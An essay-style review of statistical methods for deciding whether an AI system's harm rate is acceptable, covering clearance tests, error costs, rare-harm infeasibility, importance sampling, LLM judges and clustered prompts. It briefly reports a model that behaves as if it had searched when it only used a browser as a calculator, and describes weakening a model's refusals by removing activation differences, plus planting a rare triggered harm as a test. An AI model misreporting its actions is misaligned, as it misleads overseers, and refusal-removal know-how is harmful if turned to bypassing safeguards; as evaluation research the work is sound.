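The rule extends easily to records that include harms. In this comparison, a harm doubles the odds, and it takes 138 more clean trials to cancel it. (Wald's sequential test keeps a running total of the same kind and stops when the evidence is strong enough.)

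The number of clean trials required also depends on the prior odds. If the evaluator initially thinks the unacceptable rate is ten times as likely as the acceptable one, the number rises from 915 to 1,372. If the odds are ten to one the other way, it falls to 458. Kaur wants evaluators to publish both the cost ratio and the prior odds, so that readers can at least see these choices.

Choosing which two rates to compare can matter even more. With 9 harms in 1,000 trials, comparing 2% with 0.5% shifts the odds by a factor of 13 in favour of the acceptable rate. Comparing 1% with 0.5% shifts them by a factor of 3.5 in favour of the unacceptable rate, because 9 harms is much closer to the 10 expected at 1% than to the 5 expected at 0.5%. If the prior odds are even and both errors are equally bad, the evaluator releases the system after the first comparison and withholds it after the second. A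 prior spread over all the rates avoids this serious weakness of two-rate rules, but then somebody has to defend the whole prior.

### The cost ratio inside a default

Advocates of pricing both errors say that evaluators who use a default already weight the errors implicitly. We can find the implied weights by asking which ones would lead to the same decisions. With 1,000 trials, a 1% threshold and a uniform prior, using the test for clearance is equivalent to treating a false clearance as between 14 and 34 times as bad as a false alarm. The test for excess implies that a false alarm is between 20 and 37 times as bad as a false clearance, which few people would defend if a developer stated it explicitly.

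But these figures depend on the prior. If the rate is either 0.5% or 2%, with even odds, the test for clearance with 1,000 trials implies that a false clearance is between 3,600 and 14,500 times as bad as wrongly refusing clearance. With 299 trials, the ratio is between 23 and 94. Because the implied ratio changes with the prior and sometimes with the number of trials, the 5% level is a poor way to express how much anyone cares about either error.

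Defenders of the defaults can reply that they wanted a guarantee that holds whatever the true harm rate is, and that the 5% limit on false clearance needs no prior. This is an advantage when nobody knows how common bad systems are, but it doesn't justify setting the limit at 5%.

### Costs in the acceptance of hypotheses

Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so scientists who accept one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner thought that choosing a significance level is an ethical judgement of this kind, and that making it unconsciously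 doesn't make scientists more objective.

One reply is that scientists should report probabilities and let others act on them, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, so the harm from wrongly accepting it depends on what people then do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is correct.

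Jeffrey's advice is sensible for harm rates, but incomplete. The same model might answer questions about cooking in one product and about medication in another, where a false clearance is much worse. If an evaluator publishes the count and its confidence bounds, each buyer can apply its own L.

However, the count may already depend on judgements about which error is worse. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes a 1978 study by Dow Chemical of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists classified the same liver slides for the original study, again in 1980 for EPA, and again in 1990 for the paper industry, and reported different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 the seven pathologists had to settle disagreements by majority vote. Counting borderline slides as cancer protects public health at the risk of needless regulation, and counting them as harmless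 does the reverse. Regulators who weigh the two errors only after receiving the totals can't see how the pathologists classified the borderline slides.

The same thing can happen when someone scores a model's borderline answers. If the scorers count only clear harms, to avoid being unfair to the developer, a regulator who later applies an L of 100 applies it to a count that already favours release. An evaluation that prices both errors should therefore also report how many outcomes were borderline and what the count would be if all of them were counted as harms.

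Some philosophers still reject the whole argument. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, hold that science can set its standards of evidence without social values, and that using such values would make its conclusions less justified, partly because people disagree so much about those values. But they distinguish deciding what science should accept from deciding what to do. Releasing a system is a decision about what to do, so their objection does not rule out pricing errors there.

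### Who may set the prices

The practical objection is harder to answer. A developer who chooses both L and the prior can justify almost any decision. Suppose the developer says that a false clearance is twice as bad as a false alarm, and that past experience makes the acceptable rate ten times as likely as the unacceptable one. Kaur's rule then allows release as long as the clean result multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by no more than 5. Running no trials leaves the odds unchanged, so the developer may release the system without testing it. Even the test for excess doesn't make release look this rigorous after so little work.

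The two errors also affect developers unequally, because a delay costs them revenue while much of the damage from a harmful system falls on other people. *agent-risk* requires the organisation that runs the AI agent to declare the decision rule, the highest acceptable harm rate, the lowest acceptable success rate and how to value a run that a safety check has stopped. This is fine for a company that will pay for its own mistakes, but the results are also meant for insurers, certifiers and courts, who have good reason not to accept how the company weighs the two errors.

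A regulator could set L in advance, in public and with reasons, as Levy and Perl want a public authority to do for the acceptable failure probability. L would be controversial, but so is the threshold, and a regulator who can decide that 1% is acceptable can presumably also decide whether a false clearance is 10 or 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

The prior is harder because it is a claim about facts that the developer usually knows best. One option is to use no prior and choose the rule with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Jeffrey calls this minimax rule a counsel of extreme pessimism, since it usually amounts to adopting the least favourable prior. Conservative Bayesian inference is more moderate. The developer could argue for one limited belief, such as 50% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, and an outside assessor could reject or weaken it.

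When nobody has the authority to set L, the evaluator can still report the highest L at which release is justified under each of two or three stated priors. With a uniform prior and 9 harms in 1,000 trials, that L is about 1.2.

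## Whether counting can reach very rare harms

Anyone who weighs the consequences of both errors will demand the most evidence about the gravest harms, because a false clearance does the most damage there. These harms also have the lowest acceptable rates. A company might tolerate rude answers in 1% of conversations, but it would hardly tolerate usable help with a biological weapon in one conversation in a million. Some people think no feasible number of trials could support a release decision at rates that low. If they are right, the choice of null hypothesis matters less than finding other kinds of evidence.

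### Why the number of trials grows as 1/p0

By the rule of three, clearing a system against a threshold p0 takes about 3/p0 trials with no observed harms. A system exactly at the threshold would cause three harms on average in that many trials. A threshold ten times lower needs ten times as many trials.

If the test allows a few harms, the number of trials needed is still roughly proportional to 1/p0, where p0 is the threshold. Under the normal approximation, that number is proportional to a variance divided by the square of the gap between the threshold and the system's harm rate. The variance is roughly proportional to p0, and for a system at half the threshold the gap is p0/2, so its square is proportional to p0². With a threshold of 1%, such a system needed 1,941 trials for an 80% chance of clearance. With a threshold of 0.1%, it needs about 19,400.

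Showing excess is a different matter, because at a very low threshold a single harm can be enough:

| Threshold | Harmless trials that show clearance | Most trials in which one harm shows excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 51 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 512 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 5,129 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 51,293 |

If the limit is one harm per million trials, a single harm in 50,000 trials is enough to conclude, at the 5% significance level, that a system exceeds it. But a system at ten times the limit has only a 39% chance of causing any harm in that many trials, so the test would miss the excess more often than not. Showing at the same significance level that a system meets the limit takes about 3 million trials without a harm, 60 times as many.

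### Aircraft, reactors and cars

Engineers have met this problem when assessing safety-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy runs for an average of 1.1 million years before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once cuts the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

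They found one exception. If software receives only one input a month in use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 16 days. A popular language model is at the other extreme. If users send it a billion prompts a day, and the acceptable number of catastrophic answers is one a year, the threshold is one in 365 billion. Clearing the model then takes about a trillion trials, as many prompts as users send in three years.

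Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding such long tests. The first is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, removing six bugs cut the chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 bug fixes, but the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The second is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independent failures would produce. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are hundreds of times as common as independence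 implies, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably show none. Butler and Finelli concluded that models of joint failure can be checked at moderate failure rates, but not at the very low rates where people want to use them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by asking what a failure-free record should lead us to believe. If an observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees the software run for t0 hours without failing, then by their calculation the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is t0/(t0 + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the software has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and about a one in 1,000 chance of running another million.

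They found that other evidence adds less than people hope. If a development method has produced ten sufficiently reliable systems in ten attempts, the eleventh still has about an 8% chance of not being reliable enough. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not by enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

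Kalra and Paddock made the same argument about self-driving cars in 2016. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison with human drivers, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is lower. This figure comes from applying the rule of three to the human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied ever proposing a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though people often cite this work as setting one. The limit depends on how much testing somebody can pay for, and faster computers had already moved it. They added that when testing becomes cheap, doubts about the test equipment and the scoring matter more than the number of trials. If the evidence still falls short, a regulator can forbid the system, allow it with limited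 confidence, or openly set a looser requirement. Littlewood and Strigini regarded the last option as a political decision about acceptable risk, which seems right to me because further calculation can't settle it.

### Kaur's calculation for eight test suites

Kaur applied the zero-harm formula to eight published suites of test prompts, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. A system with a true harm rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harm on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used suite, and a 12% chance on the largest suite. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 2,995 trials, or 29,956 if the rate is 0.01%. At a rate of 1%, 299 trials are enough, and seven of the eight suites have that many. Kaur therefore defends benchmarks as evidence about common harms but rejects them for very rare ones.

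This calculation uses only one fact about each suite, its size. Kaur assumes the harm rates, uses the same ones for every suite, and treats the trials as roughly independent under a fixed scoring rule. The suites also measure different things, since one counts refusals of harmless requests. The results therefore describe what tests of these sizes could detect, not how safe any model is.

To mark where counting stops being feasible, Kaur sets a ceiling of 100,000 trials. How low a harm rate those trials can reach depends on what a clean record has to achieve. In this table, the odds compare the stated rate with half that rate:

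| Required result of a clean record | Lowest harm rate within reach |
|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 0.0014% |
| Keep the chance of false clearance below 5% | 0.0030% |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 0.0046% |
| Divide the odds by 100 | 0.0092% |

Kaur argues that if a danger is rarer than this, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is that rare.

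Kaur acknowledges that the result would be overturned by a way of searching for harmful behaviour that adapts each attempt to the last and needs fewer trials than the 1/p rule implies. If a team of experts could draw out harm from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign would divide the odds that a model is dangerous by nine. The same evidence would require about 4,400 ordinary prompts without harm if the harm rates were 0.1% for dangerous models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. These success rates are invented, and the advantage depends on the gap between them. If the team also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would be weaker evidence than the single one in the first case. Developers could measure the first success rate on a model known to be dangerous, but Kaur finds that almost none report it.

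### Sampling from a less safe model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt is harmful, using an automated judge to label the answers. This probability is often small but not zero. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each once. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

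To avoid drawing so many answers, they use importance sampling. The evaluator samples from an unsafe variant of the model and then corrects for how much more often the variant gives harmful answers. Each harmless answer counts as 0, and each harmful answer counts as:

weight = probability of the answer under the original model / probability of the answer under the variant

The average over all samples estimates the original model's probability of harm. For example, suppose the variant gives a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original gives it 0.001% of the time. The weight is then 1/10,000, and the answer contributes 10% × 1/10,000, or 0.001%, to the average.

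To make the variant, they compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, then partly remove the difference while the model writes its answer, which weakens its tendency to refuse. If they remove too much, the variant's answers become unlike the original's and the weights become erratic, so they tune the amount on a tenth of the prompts. They can also switch back to the original model after the first few words.

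The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 0.01%. However, the main comparison leaves out every prompt whose plain samples contained no harm, and those prompts have the rarest harms. For one request, the estimated probability of harm from Phi-4, another open model, was five in a trillion. Confirming by counting that the rate is no higher would take about 600 billion answers. Rewording the request raised the estimate to 0.15%, so a tiny probability for one prompt is poor evidence about users who word the request differently.

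The plain samples also show that Kaur's ceiling can be exceeded. They included more than three million answers from each of five small models, about 31 times the ceiling. But this lowers the lowest harm rate that counting can reach by only the same factor.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the harm rate, but their method doesn't give a confidence bound that an evaluator could compare with a threshold. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many runs, but it can still be too low in nearly every run. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each once in 100,000 times, and the variant gives the first kind often but the second only once in a million times. A run of 1,000 samples from the variant will almost always miss the second kind, so the estimate will be about half the true rate. About one run in 1,000 will include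 the second kind and give an estimate about 500 times too high, which brings the average over many runs up to the true rate.

### A lower bound that needs no confidence level

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also studies the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt, but it computes a lower bound. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Its possible answers therefore form a tree, and the probability of a branch is the product of the token probabilities along it. The paper's algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of those that do. This total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, because exploring the remaining branches could only increase the total.

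This works very well for showing that a harm rate exceeds a threshold. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it showed that at one setting Llama-3.2-3B gives a harmful answer to a question about robbing banks at least 1.3 times in a million. Ordinary sampling would take about 750,000 answers, on average, to produce one. If the threshold for that prompt were one in a million, the bound would prove that the model exceeds it, with no chance of a false alarm as long as the scoring is right. But the scoring was sometimes crude. In several experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any word from a short list, such as the name of a networking tool.

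A lower bound on the harm rate can never show that a system is below the threshold. The upper bound still comes from the Clopper–Pearson formula, which gave 10% for the bank question on the same budget. In principle, an evaluator could get a guaranteed upper bound from the tree by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. To bring that bound down to one in a million, those answers would have to cover 99.9999% of the probability. This is probably impractical for all but the shortest answers, because a model can phrase a harmless answer in so many ways.

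### Replaying real conversations

Neither of these methods estimates how often a model will cause harm across all its users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) try to forecast that rate for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often that fault will occur after release.

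The forecasts for GPT-5.4 drew on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 and were checked against about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When the rate of a fault changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

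An evaluator could compute an exact upper bound from the simulated replies, but it would apply only to the simulation. With 1.7 cases per 100,000 in a sample this large, the bound would be far below 35.2. The larger error came from differences between the simulation and real use, which the binomial formula does not account for.

The study includes one real test for clearance, using the 700,000 conversations from after the release. Its null hypothesis is that some new kind of misbehaviour occurs in at least 0.00286% of conversations. The test assumes that there were at most ten new kinds, and that the audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. Splitting a 5% error rate among ten kinds allows 0.5% for each. A kind exactly at the threshold would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kinds, so the test rejects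 the null if both assumptions hold. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is thin, since it rests on one fairly common fault that the audit would have caught in an earlier model.

Even this test can only measure rates far above those that matter for catastrophes. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, which is importance sampling applied to prompts instead of answers.

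### Fewer trials or more assumptions

The new methods do reduce the number of trials needed to show that a harm rate exceeds the threshold. The lower bound from Nazeri and colleagues holds however the algorithm chose its branches, and a harmful answer is still harmful if an unusual method found it. To show that the rate is below the threshold, an evaluator has to rule out harms that nobody has seen, and here the new methods replace trials with assumptions.

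With importance sampling, we can calculate how many trials an assumption replaces. Suppose that every harmful answer is at least 1,000 times as likely under the variant as under the original model. If the original's probability of harm were one in a million, the variant's would be at least 0.1%, so 2,995 harmless answers from the variant would clear the original. Plain sampling needs three million. (A real variant would give some harmful answers, and the evaluator would have to use their weights, but the assumption would do the same work.)

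Without that assumption, the evaluator has to allow for harmful answers that the variant never gives. Drawing half the samples from the original model covers this possibility, but clearance then takes about six million samples, twice as many as plain sampling. No formula can avoid this, because samples from the variant contain no information about answers it never gives.

The obvious way to check the assumption is to collect harmful answers from the original model and compute how likely the variant was to give each one. Angell and colleagues' plain samples already include many such answers. If the variant was much more likely than the original to give every one of them, that supports the assumption for harms of that kind. But at a rate of one in a million, collecting 100 harmful answers takes about 100 million samples, far more than clearance itself requires. The check is therefore practical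 only for more common harms, and relying on it for rarer ones is the extrapolation that Butler and Finelli warned against.

Planting a rare harm would be a better check. In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues found that a model occasionally began with the odd token "IAA" and then gave a harmful answer. Someone could train a model to do this about once in a million answers and read the token's probability directly from the model instead of counting. Evaluators unaware of the token would then estimate the harm rate. Repeating this with many planted harms would show how often a method reports a rate far below the true one.

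Companies can also check forecasts after release. At a harm rate of one in a million, a model that gives a billion answers a day will produce about 1,000 harms a day, so a wrong forecast should become obvious quickly if the company can recognise the harms. Nobody can use this check for a harm that must not happen even once, so the evaluator would have to test the forecasting method on less serious harms that are equally rare and assume it works as well for the grave ones.

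## Whether the counted trials support the inference

Even when harms are common enough to count, the binomial calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the scoring is correct, and that the system behaves in the test as it will in use. Real evaluations often break these assumptions, sometimes in the developer's favor and sometimes against it.

### Prompts that share a template

Few evaluators write 1,000 unrelated prompts. It is much easier to write a few dozen templates and vary the wording, but if one prompt from a template draws out harm, the others from that template probably will too. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. The design effect is the actual variance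 of the result divided by the variance that independent trials would give. With m prompts per template, it is:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A set of 1,000 prompts then provides about as much information as 294 independent ones, and a confidence interval should be about 1.8 times as wide (the square root of 3.4) as one that assumes independence.

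Kaur warns that putting 294, the effective number of trials, into the exact binomial formula is only a rough correction. The design effect describes the variance of the count, whereas an exact bound depends on the probability of each possible count. The effective number of trials is also usually a fraction, and the formula requires a whole number.

The beta-binomial model is a better alternative. It gives each template its own harm rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and parameters p(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. Given that rate, the outcomes of the template's prompts are independent. The evaluator gets the distribution of the total count by summing the counts across templates. For a fixed ρ, raising p still makes higher counts more likely, so the evaluator can calibrate the test at p0 alone.

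In the running example, suppose the 1,000 prompts come from 40 templates of 25, with a ρ of 0.1:

| | Independent prompts | 40 templates of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm at 1% (16 or more harms) | 4.8% | 16% |
| Chance of a false clearance at 1% (4 or fewer harms) | 2.9% | 17% |
| Fewest harms that should show excess | 16 | 22 |
| Most harms that should show clearance | 4 | 1 |

Harms come in bunches, so very high and very low counts are both more common than the binomial distribution predicts. This dependence makes both tests less reliable.

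The rough correction performs poorly when a test records no harms. With 294 independent trials, a system exactly at the threshold would show no harms 5.2% of the time, so even that result would just miss clearance. The beta-binomial model puts the chance at 0.7%, but that figure depends on an assumption about how harm rates vary between templates. If about one template in eleven has a harm rate of 10.9% and the rest never cause harm, the average is still 1% and ρ is still 0.1, but the chance of seeing no harms is 2.7%.

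The evaluator also needs a value for ρ, which a clean record can't provide because every template produced the same result. An estimate from a handful of harms is not much better. The evaluator could instead analyse the average for each template, using standard errors that allow for clustering. But *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a common rule that these standard errors tend to be too small with fewer than about 50 groups. This example has 40, so it is better to write more templates.

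Kaur recommends publishing ρ or an upper limit on it. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI companies, Kaur found none that reported how its trials depended on each other.

### Several answers to the same prompt

Sampling several answers to each prompt creates the same problem. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, sampled 20 answers per prompt and measured a ρ of 0.258. Its 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which measures how readily Google's Gemini models flatter users or agree with them, put the same 350 prompts to eight models under three sets of instructions. Its 8,830 answers were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, so its published confidence intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow. Neither study measured a rare harm, and ρ could be quite different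 for one.

Collecting more answers to the same prompts soon adds little information. However large m becomes, the answers to one prompt provide at most as much information as 1/ρ independent answers. With a ρ of 0.258, 20 answers are equivalent to 3.4 independent answers, and a million are equivalent to 3.9.

The evaluator must also decide whether a trial is a prompt or an answer. The rate per answer is usually the one that matters, because users receive answers. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. But as Kaur notes, Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. For one of the four prompts, about half of the answers were harmful. Depending on the other three, the rate per answer could have been anywhere from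 roughly 0.3% to 1.1%, so a reader cannot tell whether the observed rate was above or below a 1% threshold.

Similarly, if a human expert attacks a model by sending 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. Another independent trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information.

### Prompts with different harm rates

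Variation between prompts is less of a problem if the trials are independent and the evaluator only wants the average rate over a fixed list of prompts. The random-number argument for calibrating at p0 covered the case where every prompt's rate is on the same side of the threshold, and a theorem from Hoeffding (1956) covers the case where the average is on that side but some prompts' rates are not.

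Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give the exact conditions. Let p̄ be the average rate of n independent trials, and compare the count with a binomial count that has the rate p̄ throughout. Then:

- P(k ≤ c) is no larger than the binomial value if c is at most np̄ − 1.
- P(k ≥ c) is no larger than the binomial value if c is at least np̄ + 1.

In the running example, np̄ is 10 at the threshold. The cut-off of 4 for clearance is below 9 and the cut-off of 16 for excess is above 11, so the error of both tests stays below the stated level.

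Unequal rates make these tests more conservative because they reduce the variance of the count. The variance is np̄(1 − p̄) minus the sum of the squared differences between each rate and the average. Suppose that 980 prompts never cause harm and 20 cause it half the time. The average rate is 1%, but the variance is 5 instead of the 9.9 it would be if every prompt had a 1% rate, and the chances of a false alarm and a false clearance both fall to 0.6%.

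The theorem doesn't cover tests in which a single harm is enough to conclude that the rate exceeds the threshold. In such a test with 51 trials and a threshold of 0.1%, unequal rates can raise the chance of a false alarm only slightly, from 4.97% to 5.1%.

Whether differences between prompts make the tests safer, as here, or less safe, as in the template example, depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the question is the average rate over these 40 templates, the templates are not a sample and Hoeffding's theorem applies. If the 40 templates stand in for thousands of others that users might think of, as in nearly all release decisions, the evaluator may have picked an unusually harmless set, and the binomial test doesn't account for that risk.

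### When the judge makes mistakes

Human experts are too slow to score thousands of answers, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the chance that it flags a harmful answer, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the chance that it flags a harmless one. Harmful answers make up a share p of the total and harmless ones make up 1 − p, so the judge flags:

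p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

If TPR is above FPR, this rises with p. The harm rate is therefore above p0 exactly when the share of flagged answers is above a converted threshold:

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p0

An evaluator who treats flags as harms can badly misjudge a system. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. A system that never causes harm will then get about 20 flags in 1,000 trials, so the test for excess will reject the system 85% of the time and the test for clearance will almost never clear it.

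Missed harms have the opposite effect. If the judge has no false positives but catches only half of the harmful answers, a system exactly at the 1% threshold appears to have a rate of 0.5%, and the test for clearance passes it 44% of the time instead of 2.9%. With the same judge, the test for excess would flag a system with a true rate of 2% only 4.8% of the time.

Now suppose the evaluator knows that the judge has an FPR of 2% and a TPR of 90%. With p0 at 1%, the converted threshold is 2% + 88% × 1%, or 2.88%. Testing the flags against that figure restores the 5% limit on error, but most of the signal is lost:

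| 1,000 trials, 1% threshold | Perfect scoring | Judge with 2% FPR and 90% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest flags that show excess | 16 | 39 |
| Chance of detecting a 2% system | 85% | 43% |
| Most flags that still show clearance | 4 | 19 |
| Chance of clearing a 0.5% system | 44% | 16% |
| Chance of clearing a system that never causes harm | 100% | 47% |

A harmless system produces 20 flags on average and a system at the threshold produces 28.8, but chance alone moves the count by about five. By the normal approximation, an 80% chance of clearing a system whose true harm rate is 0.5% requires about 8,500 trials, compared with about 2,000 if scoring were perfect.

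These figures also assume that the evaluator knows the FPR exactly. If the evaluator assumes an FPR of 2% but the true FPR is 1%, a system whose harm rate equals the threshold passes the 19-flag cut-off 57% of the time. If the true FPR is 3%, a harmless system produces more flags than the converted threshold allows.

An evaluator can also correct the estimate instead of converting the threshold. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends subtracting the FPR from the flagged share and dividing the result by TPR − FPR. With few labels, the corrected rate can be impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked how often language models recommend items that are not in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, it had only three human-labelled examples of such items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

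### Testing with an estimated judge

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build a test for clearance that allows for uncertainty about the judge. It uses a small set of answers that humans have labelled and a large set that only the judge has scored. The human labels give estimates of TPR and FPR, from which the evaluator computes the converted threshold, q0. The system passes if the flagged share in the large set is below:

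q0 − 1.645 × √[q0(1 − q0)/N + p0² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n1 + (1 − p0)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n0]

Here N is the number of answers that only the judge scored, and n1 and n0 are the numbers of harmful and harmless answers in the human-labelled set. The first term under the root is the sampling error in the flags. The other two are the errors in estimating TPR and FPR, so the test requires a lower flagged share when there are few human labels.

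They tried the method on simulated data and on three public datasets: Jigsaw (toxic comments), Hate Speech Offensive (tweets) and SafeRLHF (labelled answers from the model Alpaca-7B). On the first two datasets, small language models classified the text and larger ones judged whether the classifications were right. They report that wrong clearances stayed within the 5% limit across 1,000 random draws per setting. The test cleared acceptable systems more often than a test on the human labels alone when the judge was good, but did worse when the judge was poor.

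For large samples, they prove that using the judge beats human labels alone exactly when:

(TPR − FPR)² > [p0² × TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − p0)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)]

This condition is much harder to meet for rare harms. For the judge with a 2% FPR and a 90% TPR, the left side is 0.77. If the threshold is 25%, as in their simulations, and the true rate is 15%, the right side is 0.40, so the judge helps. If the threshold is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%, the right side is 4.2, and the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. A judge with the same TPR would need an FPR below about 0.2% to be useful at these rates.

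Feng and colleagues also measure how much power the test loses when the evaluator has to estimate the judge's accuracy. If the evaluator knew the judge's TPR and FPR exactly, an acceptable system would almost certainly pass once the judge had scored enough answers. With estimated values, it could still fail however many answers the judge scored. By their formula, a system with a true harm rate of 0.5% would pass at a 1% threshold only about 25% of the time with 1,000 human labels and unlimited judge scores. With the same 1,000 labels and no judge, it would pass 44% of the time.

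They say that the method guarantees control of false clearance in finite samples, but their theorem only limits the error to 5% plus terms that shrink with the square root of each sample size, and it gives no numerical value for those terms. The proof uses a normal approximation, which they acknowledge may be imprecise for rare failures or very small sets of labels. At a 1% threshold, 100 human labels would include about one harmful answer, so the estimated TPR would usually be 0% or 100% and the formula would set its uncertainty to zero. Even the estimated FPR can be very unstable. The same judge had an estimated FPR of 53% in one of their examples and 0% in another, each with 25 labelled tweets. The method is reasonable for common failures, but evaluators of rare harms should not treat its 5% as a guarantee.

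Reusing an old estimate of the judge's accuracy is also risky, because that accuracy can depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one judge mark biology answers from two models. The judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR) was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. When Fiedler used one model's calibration to compare two models, one corrected result confidently favoured the wrong model.

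Asking the same judge to rate an item again adds little information. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected ten ratings per item from each of seven models. On the half of their benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A second judge built on the same model may make the same mistakes as the first. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the cases where at least one did.

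For rare harms, it is probably better to have humans check every answer the judge flags. In the example, that means reading 20 to 30 answers per 1,000. If the reviewers are right, the FPR drops to zero and the converted threshold becomes TPR × p0. With a TPR of 90%, that is 0.9%, and the zero-harm plan needs 332 trials instead of 299. The judge can still miss harms, so the evaluator needs a reliable lower limit on the TPR. If that limit is only 50%, the plan needs 598 trials.

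### From the test to real use

Kaur proves that a limit on the harm rate in a test implies nothing about the harm rate in real use without a further assumption. Suppose the system always causes harm on one kind of prompt and never on any other. If that kind makes up one in a million test prompts and nearly all real prompts, the harm rate is one in a million in the test and close to 100% in use. Running more trials would only confirm the low rate in the test.

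The evaluator therefore needs an assumption that links the test to real use. One option is to assume that no kind of prompt is more than C times as common in use as in the test. The harm rate in use is then at most C times the rate in the test. If C is 10, clearing a system at 1% means showing that its test rate is below 0.1%, which takes 2,995 harmless trials instead of 299. The assumption fails if users send a kind of prompt that the test never includes, because then no value of C is large enough.

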